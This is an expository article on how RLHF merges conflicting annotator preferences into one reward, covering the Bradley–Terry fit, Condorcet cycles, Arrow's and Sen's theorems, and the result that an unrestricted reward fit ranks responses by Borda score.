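# Combining conflicting human preferences into one AI reward: voting theory, truthful mechanisms and opinion pooling

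## How many judgments become one reward

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers commonly add a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, called *annotators*, compare the model's responses to prompts. Developers fit a numerical score, the *reward*, to these comparisons, then train the model to produce responses that score high. The model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, is called the *policy*.

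Annotators often disagree, but the policy learns from a single reward, so fitting that reward settles their disagreements, usually without anyone having chosen a rule for doing so. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how many people's conflicting preferences become one collective decision. The design of mechanisms under which people do best by reporting honestly and the theory of pooling several experts' probabilities are also relevant.

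### From comparisons to a trained policy

Developers sample two or more responses to the same prompt from a model, and an annotator picks the better one. The exact question varies widely. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes an eight-point scale with no neutral point, which annotators used for early versions of Anthropic's model Claude, and a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Other projects ask for a ranking, and a ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons. Before training, developers nearly always reduce all of this to pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, which removes the distinction between "much better" and "slightly better".

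To get from pairs to a number, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ is then

P(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns a reward gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 into 0.731, a gap of 2 into 0.881 and a gap of 3 into 0.953. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, because the probability depends only on the gap.

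Developers choose the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])),

where the sum runs over all comparisons, y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. If the reward puts the chosen response 2 points ahead, the comparison adds 0.127 to the loss. If it puts that response 2 points behind, the comparison adds 2.127. In practice r is a large neural network, so that it can also score responses that no annotator has seen.

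Consider what the loss does with a single contested pair. Let a share p of annotators prefer response a to response b. The derivative of the loss is zero exactly when σ(r(a) − r(b)) = p, so the fitted gap is log(p / (1 − p)). A 60–40 split gives a gap of 0.405. It makes no difference where the split came from. Perhaps every annotator wavers and picks a six times out of ten; perhaps 60% always want a and 40% never do. The fitted reward is the same in both cases. (With more than two responses, an unrestricted fit ranks them by Borda score, the average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival.)

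The last step trains the policy π. Simply maximising the reward would put all probability on the single highest-scoring response, and would carry the policy far from the responses that annotators actually compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base policy π₀, the model as it was before this stage:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E is the average over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

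This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective for one prompt turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π⋆. So π⋆ is the optimum. (Halpern and colleagues write β for the inverse of the weight used here.) Real training only approximates it, but the formula is a good guide to what the training aims at.

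It also shows that a small reward gap can have a large effect. Suppose the base policy produces two responses equally often, their rewards differ by the 0.405 from the 60–40 split, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy then favours the more popular response by exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1, so a response preferred by 60% of annotators is chosen over the other about 98% of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, solves the same formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The term with Z(x) cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put this expression straight into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy without a separate reward model. The loss still merges the annotators' judgments.

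### Noise or real disagreement

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods assume all human preferences reflect one true reward, apart from noise. Under that assumption, disagreement is measurement error that more data can correct. But if annotators want different things, more data only gives a more precise estimate of a compromise.

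Many datasets cannot help to decide this, because only one annotator judged each prompt. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets with several annotators per pair. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs; in HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000. Annotators diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They conflicted sharply on 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, with some finding one response significantly better and others finding the opposite.

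The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs to find out why annotators had disagreed. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Differing tastes in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers were inferring other people's motives, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Still, it is hard to call a preference for short answers a mistake. Zhang and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on both datasets, and found that the difference in reward between the two responses was similar for contested pairs and for pairs on which annotators agreed.

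Raw disagreement rates are weaker evidence of conflicting preferences than they appear, because random errors can produce the same rates. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judge every pair of responses. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of cases. Ignoring ties, four annotators who shared one ranking and each made independent errors about 18% of the time would produce the same figure. Another of Jha's results is more informative. Errors should become rarer as the quality gap between the two competing models widens, but the expert and crowd majorities diverged at almost the same rate regardless of the gap: 48.1% in the closest third of comparisons, 50.3% in the middle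 third and 51.4% in the widest.

Better evidence comes from asking people for their reasons. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI study, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four responses to each of several contested prompts, rate criteria for a good response and write their own criteria. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context, so no single response could satisfy both. The researchers chose divisive prompts, so the study provides little evidence about how common such conflicts are in ordinary use.

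The usual collection method may also hide disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries. Within every country, people varied widely in whether they preferred responses with secular or traditional values, and with an emphasis on self-expression or on security. The English responses of 21 language models clustered around one combination of these values, which matched the preferences of only 41% of the people. Annotators who see four responses with the same outlook can't show that they prefer a different one. The paper's dataset, Community Alignment, deliberately offers more varied responses. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, and 2,582 of its prompts have at least ten annotators each.

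Researchers still dispute how to treat disagreement in preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes it as an expression of plural human values and warns against discarding it as error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) objects that many annotations express no real preference, and that one must check for this before combining them. The two positions are compatible. Some disagreement is noise, some comes from people answering a question they have no view on, and a substantial part, which one needs a theory of aggregation to handle, seems to be real.

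### Profiles, majorities and cycles

A *profile* is the list of all annotators' preferences, one entry per annotator. An *ordinal* preference is a ranking, such as a above b above c. A *cardinal* preference uses numbers to also show how strong each preference is, so that a can be far above b and b barely above c. With three annotators and three responses, each annotator has 6 possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ordinal profiles, but infinitely many cardinal ones.

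The *pooled win probability* of y over y′ is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′. With unlimited comparisons of that pair, the Bradley–Terry loss depends on them only through this probability. When the probability exceeds one half, a majority of annotators prefers y.

A *Condorcet cycle*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, occurs when majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. This can happen even when every annotator's ranking is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, when there are no ties, some reward agrees with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out such a reward r, because it would require r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). If there is no cycle, some response must be unbeaten, because otherwise one could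 keep moving from each response to one that beats it until a response repeated, which would form a cycle. Giving the unbeaten response the highest reward, removing it and repeating with the rest produces a reward that agrees with every majority.

Checking for cycles of three is enough to rule out longer ones. If a beats b and b beats c in a longer cycle, then either c beats a or a beats c. If c beats a, the three form a cycle. If a beats c, dropping b leaves a cycle one step shorter. Repeating this eventually produces a cycle of three.

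Of the 216 profiles above, 12 (5.6%) are cyclic. Liu and colleagues show that if three or more annotators each rank the responses at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They extend this to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and a ranking is filled from the top by drawing responses with probability proportional to their weights. The result concerns only a single cycle among a great many responses, so it does not show that cycles are common. Moreover, the cycles in the Luce model arise because the panel is small. The chance that a random person ranks y above y′ is the weight of y divided by the sum of the two weights, so an unlimited population with unequal weights would have no cycles.

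In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two panels of five professional designers rank images from four image generators on nine criteria. Majority preferences formed a cycle on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. *TASTE* concludes that the designers shared a weak common ranking, with individual noise, and that there were no factions. The claim about factions goes too far, because two camps with exactly opposite rankings never produce a cycle, since the larger camp wins every comparison. When cycles are rare, a single ranking will often fit the majority preferences, but a large minority may still reject it.

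### Three annotators, three responses

A small example makes these ideas concrete. Three annotators judge three responses, a, b and c, to one prompt. Their rewards are as follows.

| | a | b | c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | a, b, c |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | b, c, a |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | c, a, b |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer a to b, annotators 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer c to a. These two-to-one majorities form a Condorcet cycle. The three responses are symmetrical in the rankings, so the rankings alone don't determine a winner. By total points, a wins with 4, while b and c have 3 each. Adding the points assumes that a point means the same to every annotator.

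Now let each annotator choose with Bradley–Terry noise around their own rewards. The pooled win probability is the average of the three individual ones.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.577 |
| b over c | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.527 |
| c over a | 0.047 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.503 |

All three pooled figures exceed one half, so the cycle remains. In the last one, c beats a even though a has the higher total. Annotator 1 prefers a to c by 3 points, while the other two prefer c by 1 point each, so a leads by 3 points to 2. But the logistic function flattens out as the gap grows. The gap of 3 moves the probability only 0.453 away from one half, while the two gaps of 1 move it 0.231 each, or 0.462 together. It would take about 25,000 comparisons of c and a for the resulting margin to equal one standard error, so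 nobody would notice this particular cycle in real data.

The example shows that pooled judgments can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when each annotator obeys it exactly. Under that model, the log-odds of the three comparisons, taken in order around the cycle, must sum to zero. In the pool they sum to about 0.43, so no single reward can reproduce the pooled probabilities, however much data the developers collect.

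### What a theory has to answer

The most obvious difficulty is choosing a rule for combining rankings, because that choice can decide the outcome even when everybody's ranking is known. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three candidates in which three respectable voting methods pick three different winners. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Anyone who trains on a single reward has to give up at least one of those conditions or ask annotators for more than rankings.

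Asking annotators for more information gives them an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the response with the highest total reward wins. Annotator 2 wants b to win, and can make that happen by reporting a reward of 4 for b instead of 2, which raises b's total to 5. Getting truthful reports, with or without payments, depends on the rule as much as on the people.

Finally, annotators may hold graded opinions, which can be merged in more than one way. If one annotator gives a response a 90% chance of being harmful and another gives it 20%, averaging the probabilities gives 55%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 60%. The two methods also respond differently to new evidence, which is a strong reason for choosing one over the other.

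## Arrow's theorem and its conditions

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved his impossibility theorem in 1950. Condorcet, Jean-Charles de Borda and other earlier writers had studied voting methods one at a time. Arrow instead listed properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts. He found that no method does when there are at least three options.

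### The statement

Consider one prompt, a finite set of responses and a finite number of annotators, each of whom ranks all the responses, possibly with ties. An aggregation rule turns each profile into a group preference. Arrow's theorem concerns five conditions on such a rule:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- *Group ranking*: the result is complete and transitive. For any two responses, the group ranks one above the other or ties them, and if a is at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, then a is at least as high as c.
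- *Unanimity*: if every annotator strictly prefers a to b, the group ranks a strictly above b.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group ranking of a and b depends only on how each annotator ranks a and b. If everyone ranks these two the same way in two profiles, the group must as well.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no annotator whose strict preferences the group follows on every pair in every profile.

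Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three responses. Majority voting meets them all when there are only two responses, but with three it fails to produce a ranking whenever there is a Condorcet cycle.

Independence is the least obvious condition, and most voting methods fail it. One of these is the Borda count, which ranks responses by Borda score. With three responses, this amounts to giving 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for last. Suppose five annotators judge a, b and c:

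| Profile | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rank a, b, c; two rank b, c, a | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Three rank a, b, c; two rank b, a, c | 8 | 7 | 0 |

In the top row, b beats a by 7 to 6. Two annotators then swap c and a lower in their rankings, and a beats b by 8 to 7. No annotator has changed their view of a against b. Three prefer a throughout, and two prefer b.

### The conflict in the running example

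The three annotators of the running example are enough to show the conflict for a rule that treats all annotators alike and all responses alike. Their rankings (a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b) put the three responses in symmetric positions, so the rule must tie them. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer a to b and annotator 2 prefers b to a, so by independence the rule must tie a and b in every profile with that split. Likewise, it must tie b and c whenever annotators 1 and 2 prefer b to c and annotator 3 prefers c to b.

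Now suppose annotator 1 reports a > b > c, annotator 2 reports b > a > c, and annotator 3 reports a > c > b. The annotators split on a versus b and on b versus c just as before, so the group ties both pairs, and by transitivity it must also tie a with c. But all three annotators prefer a to c, so unanimity requires the group to rank a above c.

Arrow's theorem is stronger than this because it replaces equal treatment with the weaker condition that no annotator is a dictator. It therefore also applies to rules that give some annotators far more influence than others.

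### The proof

In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) starts from a rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship and shows that it must have a dictator.

If every annotator puts b at the very top or very bottom, the group must also put b at the top or bottom, even if the annotators are evenly split. Otherwise there would be two other responses, a and c, with a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c in the group ranking. Now suppose every annotator who does not already prefer c to a moves c above a, leaving b where it is. Because b is at one end of every ranking, no annotator's ranking of a against b or of c against b changes. By independence, the group still puts a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, so by transitivity it puts a at least as high as c. But every annotator now prefers c to a, so this contradicts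 unanimity.

The next step starts from a profile in which every annotator ranks b last, so the group does too. The annotators then move b to first place one at a time, and once all have done so, the group ranks b first. At every stage, each annotator ranks b either first or last, so the group also ranks it first or last. The group's ranking of b must therefore jump from last to first when some annotator moves it. The annotator who causes the first such jump is called the pivot.

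The pivot dictates the group's ranking of any two responses a and c other than b. Suppose the pivot prefers a to c, and the others rank a and c however they like. Place b between a and c in the pivot's ranking, and leave it at the top or bottom of everyone else's, where it was at the moment of the jump. Everyone now ranks a against b as they did just before the jump, when the group had b last, so the group ranks a above b. Everyone ranks b against c as they did just after the jump, when the group had b first, so the group ranks b above c. By transitivity, the group ranks a above c. Moving b doesn't change how anyone ranks a against c, so by independence the group follows the pivot on this pair in every profile.

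The remaining pairs are those that include b. For a pair a and b, repeating the construction with a third response c in place of b produces an annotator who dictates the ranking of a against b. This annotator must be the pivot, because the group's ranking of a against b reversed at the original jump, when only the pivot's ranking changed. That could not have happened if someone else dictated the pair. So the pivot dictates every pair, which makes them a dictator.

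### Which conditions bind a learned reward

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies the theorem to reward models. A reward fitted to several annotators' comparisons is an aggregation rule, so every way of fitting it gives up one of the classical conditions, and developers usually leave that choice implicit. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, attribute the choice to the loss function and construct losses whose best-fitting rewards correspond to different voting rules. But the theorem matters for reward learning only if its conditions describe the data developers have and the result they want, and some conditions fit better than others.

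The group ranking is always transitive because the reward assigns each response a number. When majorities form a cycle, the reward fits the data badly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which the pooled win probabilities of a over b, b over c and c over a are all two-thirds. Matching each probability would require a reward gap of log 2, or 0.693, so the gaps would sum to 2.08 around the cycle, but any reward's gaps must sum to zero. By symmetry, the best reward scores all three responses equally and predicts 50% for every pair. This adds 0.057 per comparison to an unavoidable loss of 0.637. The cycle in the running example's pooled probabilities is much weaker, so the added loss there is only about 0.0025.

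Dong and colleagues also show that the loss depends on which features of a response the reward model can detect. If it can't tell two responses apart, it gives them the same score and can't detect a cycle that involves both. Richer features reduce the loss from treating different responses as the same but can expose more cycles. In experiments on three preference datasets, the total excess loss was often smallest at an intermediate number of features. This presumably comes from the limits of actual fitting, because with unlimited data and an unrestricted scoring function, the reward could always ignore the extra features. Developers can also avoid the transitivity requirement by training a policy on pairwise preferences without a reward. One possible target is a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin.

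Unrestricted domain is easier to question. Arrow required it because one chooses a rule before knowing what people prefer. Reward learning is similar, since developers usually settle on a loss function before they see the comparisons. But they may know something about the preferences in advance. The best-known example, from the economist Duncan Black, is that preferences are *single-peaked*. If the responses are arranged on a line, for instance from shortest to longest, this means that each annotator has a favourite and, of any two responses on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one.

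With an odd number of annotators and no ties, single-peaked preferences never produce a majority cycle. If the annotators are ordered by the length of their favourite response, the middle annotator's favourite beats every other response. The middle annotator and everyone whose favourite is at least as long prefer it to any shorter response, and they are a majority. The same argument works against any longer response. Every subset of the responses also has an unbeaten response, so there can be no cycle. On such profiles, majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

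Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, leaves it as an exercise to check that the cyclic profile is not single-peaked on any line. Nobody with single-peaked preferences over three responses ranks the middle one last. In the running example, each response is somebody's last choice, so none of them can be in the middle.

Differing tastes in length, which Zhang and colleagues found behind many disagreements, may well be single-peaked. But cycles can return when two features matter, such as length and formality. Suppose the annotators' ideal combinations of the two are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each annotator prefers responses closer to their ideal. Suppose also that there is one response on each side, three-tenths of the way from one corner to the next, going round the triangle in one direction. The annotators then rank the three responses in a cyclic pattern like that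 of the running example. Single-peaked preferences are therefore a plausible assumption for a narrow question but a poor one for the overall quality of a response.

Arrow also assumed that the rule receives only rankings, because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. Feedback data often contain more than rankings, such as an annotator's mark that one response is much better or only slightly better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graded inputs offer a way out of the theorem. Plain choices can also reveal strength of preference if the same annotator judges the same pair repeatedly, since under the Bradley–Terry model the frequency of each choice determines the reward gap. Adding up the rewards, as in the running example, always gives a transitive ranking and respects unanimity, and the comparison of a and b uses only the rewards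 for a and b. But points must mean the same to every annotator, and the usual pipeline discards the grades and seldom collects repeated judgments of a pair from the same person.

Unanimity and non-dictatorship are easy to satisfy when the reward is unrestricted. The Borda count respects unanimity because if everyone ranks a above b, then in each ranking a beats b and everything that b beats. Unanimity can fail, however, when a single restricted function has to score many responses at once. Non-dictatorship is so weak that a rule ignoring all but two annotators would satisfy it. Where only one annotator judges each prompt, that person alone decides the recorded comparison, but nobody is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

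### Independence and the case for Borda

So the condition that ordinary reward learning gives up is independence, since an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score.

Independence compares a rule's results across different profiles, and the economist Ian Little objected to such comparisons in 1952. He argued that if people's tastes change, nobody should expect the new group ranking to bear any particular relation to the old one. His objection is reasonable for a single decision, but developers repeatedly collect new comparisons of new responses, and they would not want the ranking of a and b to depend on which other responses they happened to sample.

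The five-annotator example shows how this can happen. In its top row, every annotator ranks c directly below b, so c could be a slightly worse paraphrase of b. If the developers had compared only a and b, a would have won by three votes to two. Adding the paraphrase makes b the Borda winner. As Halpern and colleagues point out, language models tend to produce many variants of the same answer, and the number in the comparison set depends on sampling and filtering as well as on human preference.

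The usual argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers in elections. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, illustrates this with a stylised version of the 2016 Republican primaries. 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If the 25% had moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would have won. Under a rule that satisfies independence, Rubio's position can't affect the choice between the other two.

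Maskin argues that independence is nevertheless stronger than necessary, because it prevents the group ranking from reflecting how strongly people prefer one option to another. His modified condition lets the group ranking of a and b depend on how each person ranks a and b and on how many other options that person ranks between them. This still excludes the rule in the primary example, since none of the 25% ever rank Rubio between Kasich and Trump. But it permits the reversal in the five-annotator example, where two annotators go from ranking c between b and a to ranking nothing between them.

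The number of options a person ranks between two others gives some information about how strongly they prefer one to the other, provided an outside observer has no prior reason to distinguish the options. Suppose a person's utilities for options a, b and c are three numbers, and the observer considers every assignment of those numbers to the options equally likely. The gap between a and b is the distance from the highest number to the lowest if c is between them, but only the distance between two neighbouring numbers if it is not. The expected gap is therefore larger when c is in between, so a ranking alone contains some information about intensity.

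Maskin then proves that only the Borda count satisfies unrestricted domain, the modified condition and a few others. These others require the rule to treat people alike and options alike, to respond positively when an option rises in someone's ranking, and to be continuous. They also require that if several separate groups would each arrive at the same strict ranking, the top option in that ranking also comes top when the groups are combined.

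The argument is short when everyone holds one of the three cyclic rankings. If a third of the population holds each ranking, symmetry forces a tie, as in the running example. Two-thirds of the population then prefer a to b and rank them next to each other, while the other third prefer b to a and rank c in between. By the modified condition, a and b therefore tie whenever exactly two-thirds prefer a to b. Positive response then puts a ahead when more than two-thirds prefer it and behind when fewer do. The Borda count gives the same result, because a preference for b over a with c in between is worth two points and a preference for a over b is worth one.

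For general profiles, the result depends on the condition about combining groups. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy the modified condition, unanimity, equal treatment and positive response but are far from the Borda count. Maskin replies that every voting method he knows to be in use satisfies the condition about combining groups, which is a good reason to accept it, though less fundamental than the case for unanimity.

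The assumption about utilities is the weaker point for reward learning. If c is a paraphrase of b, an observer already knows that the two have similar utilities, so a ranking that puts c between b and a reveals almost nothing about the gap in utility between b and a. Maskin's case for Borda is therefore stronger for a short list of distinct options than for a set of samples from one model, many of which are near-duplicates.

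### Measuring how far rules violate the conditions

Arrow's conditions are pass-or-fail, so a rule that violates independence in one rare profile fails just as one that violates it constantly does. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) replace two of the conditions with scores between 0 and 1. For independence, they remove each option in turn, reapply the rule to the rest, and count how many pairs change order. The score is 1 minus the ratio of that count to the largest possible count. For unanimity, they find the pair on which the smallest share of voters, M, agrees with the group ranking. The score is M / (1 − M), capped at 1. It equals 1 when the rule overrules no majority and 0 when it overrules a unanimous preference.

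In the top row of the five-annotator example, the Borda count ranks b first, then a, then c. Removing a or b leaves the order of the other two unchanged, but removing c puts a above b. That is one change out of three possible, so the independence score is 0.67. Only two of the five annotators rank b above a, so the unanimity score is 0.4 / 0.6, which is also 0.67.

Sana and colleagues calculated these scores for 1,070 Scottish local elections and for simulated ballots. They compared the Borda count with plurality voting, the single transferable vote (which elects and eliminates candidates in rounds), and two rules that give one point to each of a voter's top two or top three candidates. Borda most often had the highest scores on both measures. In one 2022 Renfrewshire contest, it scored 0.93 for independence and 1.00 for unanimity, while the single transferable vote scored 0.73 and 0.44.

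The comparison leaves out rules designed to follow majorities. Sana and colleagues describe one that achieves the highest possible unanimity score on every profile, so Borda leads only the four other rules compared. Most of the Scottish elections had six to nine candidates, so they are a weak guide to comparisons among many sampled responses. Still, the approach suits reward learning well because developers could calculate such scores on their own data.

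### How voting differs from reward learning

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against carrying results over from elections without adjustment. They list several differences:

| | Elections | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Samples from an endless range of prompts and responses |
| People | A fixed set of voters | Annotators who may not represent the users |
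| Input | Often a ranking of every candidate | Comparisons of a few pairs per annotator |
| Output | A winner or several winners | A score for any response, including new ones |
| Evaluation | Formal conditions, or the welfare that the result achieves | Accuracy of the reward, or quality of the policy, on new prompts and responses |

Arrow's theorem still applies despite these differences. A method that can score an endless range of responses from scattered comparisons should also be able to handle three responses that every annotator has ranked in full. In that case, its scores amount to a group ranking, which the theorem covers. The differences mostly add difficulties, because the reward must be accurate for responses and people that the developers have never sampled.

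Dai and Fleisig see no clear use in reward learning for a condition that forbids ties, or for one that requires an option with a majority of first places to win, because the aim is no longer to pick a single winner. Their version of unanimity, restated for scores, is much more demanding than Arrow's. If everyone in the population, including people who never annotated, would score one response above another by more than some margin, the learned reward must do so too, even for responses outside the training data. Halpern and colleagues add that developers ultimately care about the policy, but that a reward meeting desirable conditions may not produce a policy that meets them.

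Dai and Fleisig also reject the "naive interpretation" that Arrow's theorem proves decisions based on direct public input are untenable. Which conditions are desirable depends on the decision, and they are not all equally important just because the theorem includes them.

### Does the theorem rule out universal alignment?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) draws much stronger conclusions from social choice theory than Dai and Fleisig do. He argues from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align a model through human feedback while respecting democratic norms, and from a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen that aligning a model with everyone's values in this way is impossible.

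Mishra gives an example in which 30% of annotators rank three responses 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality voting picks response 2. A runoff that first eliminates the response with the fewest first places picks response 1, by 55% to 45%. (Mishra names response 1 as the plurality winner and response 2 as the majority winner, but the majorities form a cycle, so each response loses to another head-to-head.) Two companies could therefore hire annotators with identical preferences and still train different models if they used different voting rules, which is a good argument for his proposal that developers publish their voting rule.

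A rule can treat annotators equally despite Arrow's theorem. Mishra rightly notes that non-dictatorship is too weak a standard for democracy, which requires equal weight for everyone, but the Borda count meets that stronger standard. Arrow's theorem rules out combining equal weight with unanimity, independence and a transitive ranking on every possible profile, so a rule that gives up independence can meet the other conditions. Sana and colleagues reply to Mishra that measuring how closely a rule meets each condition is more useful than noting that no rule meets them all.

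Sen's theorem, from *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), concerns choices that are a person's private business, such as the colour of their walls. It shows that no rule can meet three conditions at once: it works for every profile, it respects unanimity, and it gives each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options. The theorem requires neither independence nor a transitive group ranking.

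Sen's example concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. As Econlib explains it, Mr. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads the book, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that Mr. Lewd reads it. Mr. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody does. If Prude has the final say on whether he reads it, nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. If Lewd has the same right over his own reading, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. These three rankings form a cycle, so every option ranks below another, either because of one man's right or because both men agree.

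Mishra's version of Sen's paradox contains a mistake, though Sen's theorem is still valid. The example has three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra reasons that respect for individual rights puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this conflicts with unanimity. But the resulting order, 2, 3, 1, respects the only preference that A and B share, which is for 3 over 1. To reproduce the paradox, B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3, and so would have to prefer calling the party fascist to denying it, which is the opposite of the view that Mishra gives B.

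Whether the theorem applies to human feedback depends on what people have rights over. The colour of someone's walls and what they read are their own business, but a response that one shared model gives to everybody is not obviously any one annotator's. Rights make more sense if an option specifies what every user receives, and each user has the final say over their own responses. Sen's conflict then arises only if people also care about what the model tells others, as Prude cares about what Lewd reads, and if the rule counts those preferences towards unanimity. The usual comparisons don't collect such preferences from annotators. Someone who thinks they should not count can let users decide for themselves and accept that unanimity sometimes fails.

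Mishra also concludes that any model trained on human feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This doesn't follow from Sen's theorem, which shows that for any rule there is some profile on which the conditions conflict. The preferences of actual users may or may not form such a profile. Mishra's remedy is to train separate models for particular groups, but the theorem needs only two people with rights, so making the group smaller doesn't by itself prevent the conflict. A group avoids it if its members' preferences don't conflict in Sen's way, which could also be true of a large population.

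## The voting rule hidden in ordinary reward training

Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry reward to pooled comparisons are implicitly running a Borda count. The proof is short and shows what conditions the data must meet for the result to apply.

### From the loss to the Borda count

Take one prompt and a finite set of responses. Developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution D, a random annotator chooses between them, and the supply of comparisons is unlimited. The reward is unrestricted, so each response has its own score, which can move without moving any other. Write P(y, z) for the pooled win probability of y over z, with P(y, y) = 1/2. The Borda score of y is

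B(y) = Σ D(z) P(y, z), summed over z,

and half the average Bradley–Terry loss per comparison, which is smallest at the same rewards as the full average, is

L(r) = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over y and z.

Raising r(y) reduces the loss on the comparisons that y wins and increases it on those that y loses. Adding up both effects, and using the fact that P(y, z) and P(z, y) sum to 1, gives

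∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · Σ D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)].

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

B(y) = Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The function f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)) is strictly increasing in t and is the same for every response. Since B(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The fit reproduces each response's average win rate, but not necessarily the result of any particular pair.

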